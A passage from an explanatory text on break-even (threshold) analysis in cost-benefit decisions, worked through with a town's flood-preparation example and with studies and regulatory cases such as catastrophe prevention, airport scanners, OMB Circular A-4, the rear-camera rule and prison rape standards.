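|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
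| Climate | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

For the mega-virus and nuclear terrorism, the fall in consumption includes an allowance for deaths. Each catastrophe in the table would be worth preventing if it were the only one society could prevent. But if η is 2, society should prevent only five of them, leaving out climate and earthquakes. If η is 4, it should prevent only the mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism and floods. It should not prevent storms, even though it would pay four times the cost of preventing them if it did nothing about the other dangers. A higher η means greater risk aversion, which strengthens the case for preventing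 a climate catastrophe because such a catastrophe is rare but severe.

In the model with η = 2, if society does not act on the other six dangers, preventing a climate catastrophe is worthwhile if it would otherwise happen more often than once every 300 years. If society has already dealt with the five catastrophes on its list, this break-even frequency rises to once every 210 years. The estimated frequency is once every 250 years, so whether prevention is worthwhile depends on what society does about other dangers, such as viruses and terrorism.

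These results should not guide policy. Martin and Pindyck found no estimate of the cost of preventing a mega-virus, so they guessed it, and they based the frequency of nuclear terrorism on an average of widely differing opinions. Their model also excludes tails fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. But the dependence between thresholds does not come from the particular numbers. That dependence disappears in their model if utility is logarithmic, because the effects of the other catastrophes and their costs then cancel out. It is also negligible for a few projects that are small relative to the economy, such as the town's barriers.

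### Counting only people alive today

The loss from a global catastrophe depends above all on whose lives the analyst counts. An estimate that includes everyone who might be born could justify almost any expense. In 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley asked whether the US government should spend more on preventing such catastrophes even if it counted only the lives of its current citizens.

They considered nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Drawing on published estimates, they put the combined risk at about 1.85% over a decade. They proposed a package of measures, including vaccine research, better laboratory safety, arms control and AI safety research, and expected it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed the package would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

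With a world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. The package would therefore reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 79% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them is about $510 billion, or 1.3 times the cost.

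This loss is enormous but finite, because it is the sum of what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. The benefit is about $1,500 per American, and the cost is about $1,200. At $40 billion a year, the package is also too small relative to the American economy for Martin and Pindyck's objection to matter much.

The package would still break even if the value of a life were about 22% lower than assumed, at roughly $5.5 million. The Department of Transportation's main estimate was $11.8 million, so this input looks fairly safe. The reduction in risk could also be about 22% lower, at 0.078 percentage points, but much less evidence supports the assumed figure. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and consider 0.5 points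 more reasonable, but there has been no catastrophe of this size to check either figure against.

If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the benefit to present citizens would be about $255 billion at $7 million per life, and the package would fail the test. At $11.8 million per life, the benefit would be about $430 billion, and the package would narrowly pass. Both totals leave out the lives of people in other countries and the loss of future generations, which has no agreed price.

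## When several estimates are wrong together

The town's hydrologists think the chance of a flood could be as low as 7%, and the loss could be as low as $60 million according to its damage models. Neither figure alone would reverse the decision, because the break-even values are 5% and $50 million. But if both low figures are right, preparing avoids an expected loss of only 0.07 × 0.40 × $60 million, or $1.68 million. That is less than the $2 million cost of preparing, so the town should do nothing, even though every input is still above its break-even value.

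The town cannot rely on all three 50% margins at once, because an error in one input leaves less room for errors in the others.

### Joint break-even values

Suppose that n of the inputs fall below their estimates by the same fraction d. The expected loss avoided becomes (1 − d)ⁿprL. Setting this equal to C and solving for d gives

d = 1 − [C/(prL)]^(1/n).

If one input is wrong, the ordinary margin applies, and spending breaks even when that input falls to C/(prL) times its estimate. If several inputs fall by the same proportion, each can be closer to its estimate at break-even. The multiplier is the square root of C/(prL) for two inputs and the cube root for three. For the town, C/(prL) is 1/2, so the decision reverses if two inputs each fall by more than about 29%, or three by more than about 21%.

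| Benefit-cost ratio | Fall in one input | Fall in each of two | Fall in each of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 54% |

A project needs a ratio of 4 to break even if two inputs are halved, and a ratio of 8 if all three are. The cost estimate can also be wrong. If the town's preparation cost 19% more than planned, a drop of only 16% in each of the three inputs would bring the project down to break-even.

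Assuming that all three estimates fall by the same percentage keeps the formula simple, but some estimates are much less certain than others. In general, the town breaks even when the fractions of the three estimates that remain after the falls multiply to 1/2. If the percentage error in the recovery share were three times as large as the error in each of the other two estimates, the decision would reverse when the recovery share fell by 36% and the other two fell by 12% each.

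The combinations that break even form a surface, prL = C. Preparing is the better choice when prL is above C, and doing nothing is better when it is below. One-at-a-time analysis finds three points on this surface, each by changing one of the town's estimates and holding the others fixed. If the loss stays at $100 million, the surface reduces to a curve on which pr = 0.02. This curve includes a 5% chance of a flood with a 40% recovery share, and a 10% chance with a 20% share. A higher value of one input can make up for a lower value of the other, but only within limits. If the chance of a flood is below 2%, even perfect barriers are not worth $2 million.

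Doctors can use a similar curve when patients differ both in how likely they are to have a disease and in how badly they suffer from it. Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie, in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, give carpal tunnel syndrome as an example. They measure health from 0, the worst possible state, to 1, the best. Let U be the improvement a perfect cure would bring, P the probability of disease, C the cost of treatment on the same scale, and E the average health of a patient with the disease after treatment, before subtracting that cost. The doctor should treat when U is above

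C/P + (1 − E).

If C is 0.05 and E is 0.95, a patient with a 50% chance of the disease should have the treatment if U is above 0.15. At a 10% chance, U must be above 0.55. A patient whose U is below 0.10 should not have the treatment even if the diagnosis is certain, because the cost and the imperfect result outweigh the benefit.

### Showing two inputs in a table

A surface is hard to print, but a table can show part of it. Stewart and Mueller do this for secondary cockpit barriers by calculating the break-even attack rate for three levels of risk reduction and four sizes of loss. To two significant figures, their inputs give these yearly rates:

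| Additional share of hijackings stopped | $10 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $200 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5% | 0.90% | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.54% | 0.27% | 0.14% |
| 15% | 0.90% | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0.045% |

The break-even rate ranges from one attempt every 22 years to one every 2,200 years. For an official who expects one attempt a century, the barriers fail to break even only if the loss is about $10 billion and they stop 5% of hijackings or fewer. They break even in the other ten cells, but the chance that they are worthwhile is not necessarily ten in twelve, because the cells are not equally likely. The loss in the last column is twice what Stewart and Mueller consider the upper bound for a single aircraft.

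The rows also come from changing one assumption at a time. The 3% row covers a barrier that works half as well as expected, or a checkpoint that stops 50% of hijackers instead of 10%. If both were true, the barriers would stop only about 1.4% of hijackings. With a $10 billion loss, they would then break even at about 9.8% a year, more than twice the highest rate in the table. A two-way table therefore covers joint errors in the two inputs it displays, but can miss joint errors in the assumptions behind them.

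### Estimates that depend on each other

So far, the errors could occur in any combination. Often one estimate affects another. Suppose that the town faces two kinds of flood:

| Share of floods | Loss if unprepared | Recovery share | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| 25% | $280 million | 10% | $28 million |
| Average | $100 million | 40% | $22 million |

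The average loss and the average recovery share are the same as before, and multiplying them still gives $40 million. But preparation recovers only $22 million on average, because it works worst in the floods that do most of the damage. The expected loss avoided is 10% of $22 million, or $2.2 million, and the benefit-cost ratio falls from 2 to 1.1. The break-even probability rises from 5% to 9.1%, so a small error in the estimated 10% probability could reverse the decision.

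The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Otherwise,

average of rL = (average r × average L) + covariance of r and L.

The covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be low when the other is high. Here it is −$18 million. If the recovery share were 30% in the small floods and 70% in the large ones, it would still average 40%, but preparation would recover an average of $58 million and the ratio would be 2.9.

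The town can correct the mistake by weighting each flood's recovery share by the damage that flood does, which gives $22 million / $100 million, or 22%. The ordinary formulas then work. But this requires the engineers to estimate how well the barriers would perform in floods of different sizes, and they may know least about the largest floods.

Dependence can also come from a shared cause. Suppose the town's advisers think that two climate scenarios are equally likely. In the wet one, the chance of a flood is 15% and the loss is $140 million. In the dry one, the chance is 5% and the loss is $60 million. With a recovery share of 40%, preparation avoids an expected $8.4 million in the wet scenario and $1.2 million in the dry one. The average is $4.8 million, but there is a 50% chance that the dry scenario is right and preparing is a mistake. If the chance of a flood and the loss were independent,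 the average would be $4 million, as in the running example, and preparing would be a mistake only if both were low, which has a 25% chance.

### Simulating the threshold

When many inputs are uncertain, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from a range, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a positive net benefit is the probability that the spending is worthwhile, given the assumptions.

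*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011) applies this to airport machines that look for explosives under passengers' clothing. The scanners would cost American taxpayers $1.2 billion a year. Stewart and Mueller estimate that a suicide bomber trying to destroy an airliner would have a 9.8% chance of success without the scanners. They assume that scanners would separately halve the chances that the bomber boards undetected, that he sets off the bomb and that the bomb is powerful enough. The bomber's chance of success would fall to an eighth of 9.8%, or 1.2%, so the scanners would stop an additional 8.6% of attacks.

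To allow for uncertainty, they let this figure range from 5% to 10% and the loss from $2 billion to $50 billion. At the midpoints, the break-even rate is $1.2 billion / (0.075 × $26 billion), or 0.615 attacks a year. Only attacks by bombers boarding at American airports count, which excludes the attempts with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009. The simulation then gives the attack rate needed for different levels of confidence that the scanners pay for themselves:

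| Shape of the distributions | 10% confidence | 50% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.37 a year | 0.63 a year | 1.6 a year |
| Uniform (all values equally likely) | 0.34 a year | 0.64 a year | 2.5 a year |
| Triangular (small losses and high risk reductions more likely) | 0.41 a year | 0.91 a year | 3.3 a year |

The last column is much higher because 90% confidence requires the scanners to pay for themselves even if the loss is near the bottom of its range. With a $5 billion loss and a 7.5% risk reduction, there would have to be 3.2 attacks a year for the scanners to break even.

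The low end of the range therefore matters a lot. Raising the minimum loss from $2 billion to $5 billion reduces the highest of the three 90% figures from 3.3 to 2.0 attacks a year. Doubling the maximum loss instead, to $100 billion, reduces it to 2.1.

For the first two shapes, a risk-neutral government would buy the scanners if it expected more than about 0.6 attacks a year, without requiring 90% confidence. At that rate, a net loss would be about as likely as a net gain. Requiring 90% confidence before spending treats doing nothing as the safe choice. Someone who wanted 90% confidence before rejecting the scanners would reject them only if they expected fewer than about 0.34 to 0.41 attacks a year.

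The simulation also uses the same loss for every attack in a run. If the loss varied between attacks, high and low losses would partly cancel out over the years, and 90% confidence would require fewer attacks. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a range describes variation between events or uncertainty about their average. The method also needs a distribution for every input and an assumption about how the inputs are related. Stewart and Mueller use tables instead of a simulation in their later paper on hijackings because they have too little information about how often each layer of security detects an attacker.

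Simulation can change even the basic break-even value when the model contains jumps or curves. If a barrier is three metres high and floods are equally likely to reach two metres or four, half of them go over it. The average flood only just reaches the top, so a calculation based on the average would show the barrier always working.

Pieters, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis*, show how large the error can be. They asked what share of typhoid patients in Uganda would need hospital treatment for vaccination to be worthwhile, if the government would pay $800 for each additional year of healthy life. The government could vaccinate babies and also run a catch-up campaign for children up to age 5 or 15.

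With every other input fixed at its average, the larger campaign became the best choice at a hospitalisation rate of 9.2%, and the smaller one was never best. Pieters and colleagues then fixed the hospitalisation rate at several values and, for each one, drew the other inputs 10,000 times and averaged the results. This made the smaller campaign the best choice between 6.0% and 7.4%, and the larger one the best choice above 7.4%. At a rate of 8%, a planner using the 9.2% threshold would leave children unvaccinated when the larger campaign was the best option.

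The full calculation took almost four minutes for each threshold. Pieters and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to an existing set of simulated results, which gave nearly the same thresholds in less than a second. But this shortcut can produce a threshold where none exists. It did so for the length of the illness in Uganda, with a margin of error that covered almost every plausible value.

### The untested corners

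*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to argue against changing one input at a time, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) restates the argument. If three inputs can each vary within a range, their possible combinations fill a cube with the best estimates at the centre. Changing one input at a time moves from the centre towards the middle of a face, never towards a corner. All the points tested lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the volume. Even these figures overstate how much is tested, because the points lie only on lines through the centre.

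The corners are where several estimates are wrong together. Their share of the volume is not the probability that the truth lies there. If the inputs are independent and usually close to their estimates, extreme combinations will be rare. Nor does that share show that the decision would change in a corner. In the basic model, the town can check any corner by multiplying three numbers. The objection is much more serious for a model with jumps and dozens of inputs, where results near the centre may be a poor guide to results in the corners.

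Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why analysts still change one input at a time. Analysts can easily see which input caused the result, and large models are more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. A less defensible reason is that the full range of results may be embarrassingly wide, and a client who hoped for a clear recommendation may not want to hear that the project could bring either a large gain or a large loss.

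### Info-gap robustness

Info-gap theory is a way to test joint errors without assigning probabilities to them. Its founder, Ben-Haim, asks in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) how wrong the models behind a decision can be while still guaranteeing an acceptable outcome. Worst-case analysis instead estimates how bad the outcome could get, so it needs a meaningful worst case. Ben-Haim recommends the info-gap approach when nobody can say how large the errors might be.

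Suppose the town will accept any outcome that at least breaks even, and that each of its three estimates could be too high or too low by up to the same percentage. The worst case is that all three are too high. Preparing is therefore acceptable as long as no estimate is off by more than 21%, the joint break-even value for three inputs.

The better option depends on how much net benefit the town needs. The $500,000 flood warning system would recover 20% of the loss, for an expected net benefit of $1.5 million, compared with $2 million for the full preparation. But its benefit-cost ratio is 4, so it would still break even if all three estimates were 37% too high. A town that only needs to break even should therefore prefer the warning system. If the town needs a net benefit of at least $1 million, both options would still provide it if all three estimates were 9% too high. If it needs $1.4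 million, the estimates can be 5% too high for the full preparation, but less than 2% too high for the warning system. Ben-Haim calls this kind of switch "preference reversal".

The main objection is that the method measures robustness only around the starting estimate. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), Sniedovich criticises the use of such a measure against severe uncertainty. He makes the same point to ecologists in a companion article (2012), calling such models "utterly unsuitable" when the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which are likely. If the engineers' 40% is little more than a guess and the true figure could be 10%, knowing that the decision survives errors of 21% offers little reassurance.

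Ben-Haim replies that the size of the tolerated error matters, because a small one justifies confidence in the decision only near the original estimates, while a large one makes the decision safe over a wide range. But judging whether 21% is large requires some idea of how wrong the estimates are likely to be, which the percentage does not provide. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), a page critical of the theory, quotes Ben-Haim's 1994 warning that the tolerated error "has no connotation of likelihood". Hayes and three co-authors reviewed the theory in 2013, and *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes their advice that users should explain why the theory would be useful in their case.

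Sniedovich's objection also applies to ordinary margins, since they too measure distance from an estimate, but not to the break-even surface, because the town can draw prL = C without estimating p, r or L. When the estimates are very poor, the town will learn more from asking which side of the surface the true values are likely to be on than from measuring how far its estimates are from the surface.

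### When the simple method is enough

Pieters and colleagues recommend one-at-a-time thresholds only if the model is linear and its inputs are uncorrelated. The product prL is not strictly linear, but it changes in proportion to each input when the others stay fixed. If the inputs are independent, the town can therefore calculate the correct break-even value for each one using their averages. It needs a more elaborate method if the inputs depend on each other in a way that their averages don't reflect, or if the model contains a jump, such as a barrier that fails above a certain height.

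A quick check for joint errors is to multiply together the least favourable plausible value of each input. If the product is greater than the cost, preparing is better anywhere in those ranges, however the inputs are related. If the product of the most favourable values is less than the cost, doing nothing is better.

For the body scanners, the most favourable values are a $50 billion loss and a 10% risk reduction, which give a break-even rate of 0.24 attacks a year. An official who was sure attacks would be rarer than that could have rejected the scanners without a simulation. With the least favourable values, the break-even rate is 12 a year, and the simulation is useful only for attack rates between the two.

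The same check does not settle the town's decision, because preparing costs $2 million and the expected benefit could be higher or lower than that. With the least favourable values (a 7% chance of a flood, a 10% recovery share and a $60 million loss), the expected benefit is $420,000. With the most favourable values, it is $14.3 million. The town therefore has to consider how likely it is that the estimates combine to give a benefit below $2 million.

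## Judging whether an estimate clears its threshold

The town's barriers must recover at least 20% of the loss to break even, and its engineers think they could recover anything from 10% to 60%. More arithmetic won't settle which figure is right, so someone has to judge how well the barriers would work. Two competent people could accept the same threshold and still disagree about whether the barriers are worth the money. Governments have rules about when officials should calculate a threshold but leave most of this judgement to the officials.

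### Official guidance

American agencies must analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews these analyses and gives instructions for them in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, which Sunstein quotes, OMB told agencies to carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis if they could not quantify effects of a rule that were likely to be important. Agencies should also name the most important of these effects, explain why they matter, and use "professional judgment" to decide how much weight they deserve.

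OMB replaced this text in November 2023. The new *Circular No. A-4* (2023) made break-even analysis optional and required agencies not to imply that they knew whether a rule's net benefit was positive when they did not. OMB added an example with two unknowns. A pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths valued at $190 million, so it needs another $10 million of benefits to break even. The pollution also makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year, a total of 200,000 days. The rule breaks even if it prevents all of those days and each is valued at $50, or if it prevents a tenth of them and each is valued at $500. An official who values a day of illness at $200 only has to judge whether the rule would prevent at least a quarter of them.

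This version lasted less than 15 months. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one (Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Cordes (2026), who had reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, also dates the rescission to that month. Although the order was meant to reduce regulation, it restored the 2003 circular's firmer instruction to consider benefits that agencies cannot quantify.

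The Green Book's requirement to calculate switching values is broader because it also covers projects like Option Willow, whose costs and benefits all have prices. An official who knows that Willow's investment cost could overrun by 29% before reaching its switching value still has to judge whether it will overrun by that much.

### Bounds, comparisons and conditions

Sunstein wants agencies to be more disciplined in judging whether an estimate clears its threshold. He is mainly concerned with cases where they lack knowledge. An agency may know how many people a rule would help but not what the help is worth, or it may know what each case is worth but not how many cases the rule would prevent. Some people object to valuing dignity in money at all. Sunstein replies that a government will spend some definite amount on dignity whether or not it admits to making a trade-off.

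He thinks break-even analysis works best when the agency can put a floor or a ceiling on the unquantified benefit. He imagines a rule that would cost $200 million and make lakes and rivers cleaner, with no effect on human health. If it would slightly improve 20 small lakes, each improvement would have to be worth $10 million for the rule to break even, which is hard to believe. If it would greatly improve 200,000 bodies of water, some of them very large, each improvement would have to be worth only $1,000. In both cases, the agency can say which side of the threshold the benefit is probably on without estimating the benefit itself.

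If the agency has no such bound, Sunstein suggests comparing the missing benefit with something that already has an official value. American agencies value a statistical life at about $9 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If people will each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, then 100,000 people will together pay $9 million to prevent one death on average. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a non-fatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. An agency could reject a rule without valuing the injury it prevents if breaking even would require each prevented injury to be worth more than $9 million.

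When both methods fail, the agency can at least state the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile. Sunstein calls this a conditional justification. It may not settle the decision, but it lets others see the assumptions, argue with them and check them later.

Sunstein tests the idea on a rule that would reduce the risk of a financial meltdown. The rule might cost from $300 million to $5 billion, and a meltdown might cost from $150 billion to $51 trillion. With the most expensive rule and the least expensive meltdown, the rule would have to reduce the chance of a meltdown by $5 billion / $150 billion, or 1 in 30, to break even. With the least expensive rule and the most expensive meltdown, a reduction of 1 in 170,000 would be enough. An official who thought the rule would reduce the chance by 1 in 1,000 could not tell whether it was worth having. Sunstein accepts that regulators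 may occasionally know so little that they simply have to pick.

### The rear-camera rule

The 2014 rule on rear-view cameras is an easier case, because the US Department of Transportation could measure much of the benefit. The unmeasured benefits had to cover the gap between its estimates of the costs and of the measured benefits:

| | Measured benefits of $265 million | Measured benefits of $396 million |
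|---|---|---|
| Costs of $546 million | $281 million | $150 million |
| Costs of $620 million | $355 million | $224 million |

The department also gave less likely figures of up to $924 million for costs and $595 million for benefits. With those figures, the gap could be as large as $659 million, or there could be no gap.

The department listed benefits it had not measured, such as easier parking, but according to Sunstein it did not ask whether they added up to enough, so he tries to work this out himself. He supposes that easier driving and parking are worth at least $30 per car, which he says would add $180 million. The draft of his article gives the number of cars as 60,000, but the total requires 6 million. He then cites research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure. This adds $45 million, which implies that the rule would save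 about five young children a year.

The two additions total $225 million, enough to fill the $150 million gap and the $224 million gap, but not the other two. Sunstein also tries a value of $27 million per child, which would raise the total to $270 million. To fill the largest gap, the rule would then need another $85 million of benefits, or $17 million for each of the five children. Sunstein asks how much it would be worth to spare parents the knowledge that they had killed their own child. Some of that value may already be included in the $18 million per child, since people who pay to protect their children are partly paying to avoid grief.

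Sunstein concludes that the department's decision was entirely reasonable, but four-fifths of the $225 million depends on his assumption, made without evidence, that the convenience is worth $30 per car. If the extra value of children's lives is $45 million, the convenience would have to be worth about $18 per car to fill the smallest gap and $52 to fill the largest. Sunstein notes that a camera would cost about $45 for many cars and that many buyers had not chosen to pay for one. This suggests that they valued it at less than $45, although he points out that people may value an unfamiliar device more once they have used it. Buyers' choices are consistent with most of the range from $18 to $52, so the decision was reasonable, but the rule did not clearly pass the threshold.

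### Farber's objections

The legal scholar Daniel Farber replied to Sunstein the same year in *Breaking Bad?* (2014). He accepts that break-even analysis is sometimes useful but doubts that it should decide cases where agencies cannot measure the benefits.

Agencies use break-even analysis because they cannot make a reliable estimate. Farber thinks it may be too optimistic to expect the same people to produce reliable upper and lower limits. He grants that limits are easier, since someone who cannot say that a risk is 15% may still be confident that it is between 10% and 20%. How much this objection matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, a rough lower limit of 10% is good enough even if it is several times too high, but a threshold of 12% falls between the two limits, so they cannot show whether the risk clears it.

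Farber also expects the limits to be biased. Members of a close-knit agency may come to share an extreme view and ignore evidence against it. Years without a disaster can persuade officials that a risk is negligible, and people tend to be optimistic and to care too little about future losses. His examples of dangers that officials failed to take seriously include terrorists using airliners as weapons, a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown, and poor residents being unable to leave New Orleans before a hurricane. The OMB staff who review regulations may have the same biases, especially since much of their work is restraining agencies they consider overzealous.

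An agency that wants to regulate may be biased in the opposite direction. Sunstein's appendix includes a 2011 rule on loading and unloading tank trucks. The regulators calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented about 40% of the accidents it targeted. They then judged, from published research and expert opinion, that 40% was a reasonable assumption. They may have been right, but nobody reading their analysis could tell whether the threshold had influenced the estimate. Asking experts for their estimated range before showing them the threshold would remove that doubt.

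Sunstein could answer that officials bring the same biases to any decision, and that a stated threshold at least shows outsiders what the officials must be assuming. Farber fears that a number will instead make a political choice look objective. Neither has much evidence. Farber points out that Sunstein cites no experiments or follow-up studies showing that break-even analysis improves officials' decisions. Farber calls his conclusions tentative, and he cites no studies comparing his alternatives with break-even analysis either.

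Another objection, from Farber, is that officials should not decide only on whether the harm will "more likely than not" exceed the threshold. A small chance of a very large loss, as with the town's rare $300 million floods, can raise the expected loss above the threshold even when the actual loss will probably be below it.

This objection is strong against a common way of using thresholds, but not against Sunstein's proposal. He tells agencies to use expected values where they can and to consider how far benefits might fall above or below the threshold. It is harder to protect against an outcome nobody has thought of, because an expected value leaves it out too.

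Farber's last objection is to comparisons with values already assigned. He says that comparing the value of a sea otter with the $9 million value of a human life is like comparing "the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". The $9 million reflects the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, while the value of an otter depends on tourism, ecology and how much people care about animals. Even a small improvement in water quality could be worth more than $9 million to a large fishery.

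He also shows how easily the wording of a comparison can change the answer. Suppose ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons of a pollutant into a lake every day. Many people might agree that preventing one gallon is worth the price of a cigarette, about 25 cents. But 120,000 gallons at 25 cents each comes to $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year. The same people might have said that a slightly cleaner lake could not be worth more than a human life.

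Sunstein's comparisons are most reliable when both values concern small risks to one person. Someone will usually pay less to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of a broken leg than the same chance of death, so the $9 million value of a statistical life is a sensible ceiling for the value of preventing a broken leg. The value of a lake can exceed $9 million because a lake may benefit a million people at once.

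### Farber's alternatives

Farber suggests asking the public when officials cannot say what a benefit is worth. In a stated-preference survey, researchers describe a policy and ask people how much they would pay for it. Farber sees no reason to prefer an official's intuition about otters to that of a bus driver or a schoolteacher, and compares Sunstein's method to a survey of very few officials. Sunstein distrusts these surveys because people often offer about the same amount however large the environmental problem is. Economists disagree about how much of this problem better questions can solve. A flawed survey could still be useful if the answers were far enough from the threshold.

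When the probability is uncertain, Farber would consult experts beyond the agency's own staff. If nobody can choose between several possible probabilities, one method he describes is to take a weighted average of the worst and best plausible results, with more weight on the worst if the decision maker is cautious. The town's barriers might recover anywhere from 10% to 60% of the loss. If the worst case gets a weight of w, the average is 10%w + 60%(1 − w), which equals the required 20% when w is 0.8. The town should therefore prepare unless it gives the worst case more than 80% of the weight.

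Farber likes this method because it makes officials consider the extremes. He acknowledges that it gives the same answer as break-even analysis whenever the whole range is on one side of the threshold. When the range includes the threshold, the answer depends on w, and the town has no evidence about what w should be. The method then replaces a question about barriers with one about how cautious the town should be, which elected officials may be better placed to answer.

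He also suggests using fewer numbers, as in scenario analysis, where officials imagine several quite different futures, including some in which their own assumptions fail. This could help them consider dangers that an expected value leaves out. American law already requires other bodies to describe uncertainties in words. Companies must tell investors about uncertainties that could seriously affect their finances, and agencies that write environmental impact statements must discuss possible catastrophes, even unlikely ones, if there is credible evidence for them. Courts can enforce such rules. In 2003 a federal appeals court set aside the approval of new railway lines to coal mines, partly because the regulator had not discussed the air pollution from burning the coal. The court held that the regulator could foresee the kind of pollution, even though it did not know how much there would be.

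An agency can provide both a good description of the unmeasured effects and a threshold, which is how large those effects would have to be for the spending to break even.

If the answer is still unclear, Farber would look to the law or to elected leaders. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires air pollution limits to include a margin of safety, which suggests that Congress wanted officials to lean towards protection when in doubt. Such a rule works well alongside break-even analysis, because the threshold shows which cases are close enough to need a tiebreaker.

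### Standards against prison rape

Both men discuss national standards that the US Department of Justice issued in 2012 to prevent rape in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. The department expected the standards to cost $468.5 million a year but did not estimate how many rapes they would prevent. It valued the total harm from sexual abuse at $46.6 billion a year in prisons and jails and $5.2 billion in juvenile facilities. The standards would therefore break even if they reduced this combined $51.8 billion by 0.9%, which the department expressed as 1,671 fewer victims a year.

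Sunstein and Farber both question the prices behind the $51.8 billion. The department valued the most serious abuse of an adult at $310,000 or $480,000. The lower figure came from a survey that asked people in one part of the country what they would pay to prevent a rape. Sunstein objects that the survey was not about prisons and that it measured what society would pay rather than what the people at risk would pay. The higher figure came from compensation in legal cases, which Sunstein considers the best evidence available. Farber notes the two figures imply that someone would accept a 1 in 100 chance of rape each year for about $4,000 in extra pay. He sees no reason to trust that estimate.

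These doubts make little difference to whether the standards were better than nothing. If the department had overstated the harm by a factor of ten, the standards would still break even by preventing 9% of it. The gap in the evidence that they would work matters more. Sunstein says the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 cases. A 1% reduction is a modest target for a national programme, but the department had only its own judgement that the programme would meet it.

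Farber's better criticism is about how strict the standards should have been. Several commenters on the proposal asked for stricter ones because the proposed standards passed the test so easily. The department refused, partly because some states might not fully adopt rules that cost more. Farber finds this unconvincing, since a state that ignored the rules would lose the benefits but also avoid the costs. He thinks break-even analysis made the refusal easier by presenting a choice between this rule and no rule.

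The department could have avoided this by calculating a second threshold. Stronger standards that cost an extra $518 million a year would have been worth adding if they prevented one more percentage point of the harm. Officials confident that the original standards would prevent far more than 0.9% of the harm would have had to explain why they expected stronger ones to add less than one point. The law that called for the standards also supported strictness, because Congress wanted "zero tolerance" of prison rape, although it also wanted to limit the cost to prisons.

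### Reporting a threshold

A sound report states the threshold, the period it covers and the values of the inputs held fixed, so that readers can repeat the calculation and disagree with the judgement. It should also express the threshold in units that do not make it look smaller or larger than it is.

The Department of Justice's analysis of rules that give wheelchair users more space in public toilets shows why units matter. For rooms with doors that open outwards, the measured costs exceeded the measured benefits by $32.6 million a year. Spread over 677 million uses a year, the rule breaks even if the added safety, independence and dignity are worth just under 5 cents per use. For doors that open inwards, the shortfall was $19.14 million over 8.7 million uses, so the threshold was $2.20 per use. Sunstein warns that such per-use amounts can mislead. For someone who uses the toilet at work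 twice a day, 300 days a year, the thresholds are about $29 a year for the first kind of room and $1,320 for the second. Readers need the yearly figures and the national totals as well as the cost per visit.

The report should then give the uncertain input's expected value, its plausible range and the reasons for both ends. It should also identify who provided these figures and whether they had already seen the threshold. If two inputs are unknown, a table like OMB's is more informative than a single break-even value.

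Effects that nobody can measure belong in the report too. In its 2023 guidance, OMB asked agencies to list them in a prominent table, mark the most important and explain what data they would need to measure them. Leaving a benefit out has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. This matters equally for repeals. If an agency repealed the camera rule and counted only the measured effects, it would report a saving of $150 million to $355 million, even if the omitted benefits were worth more. Farber (2026) argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that the Trump administration's agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the regulations they are rolling back.

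Finally, the report should give a threshold against each serious alternative, not only against doing nothing. The town's $2 million preparation beats doing nothing if it recovers at least 20% of the loss, but it must recover at least 35% to beat the $500,000 warning system. Officials who saw only the 20% threshold would think they had far more room for error than they do.

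## Which estimate most needs research

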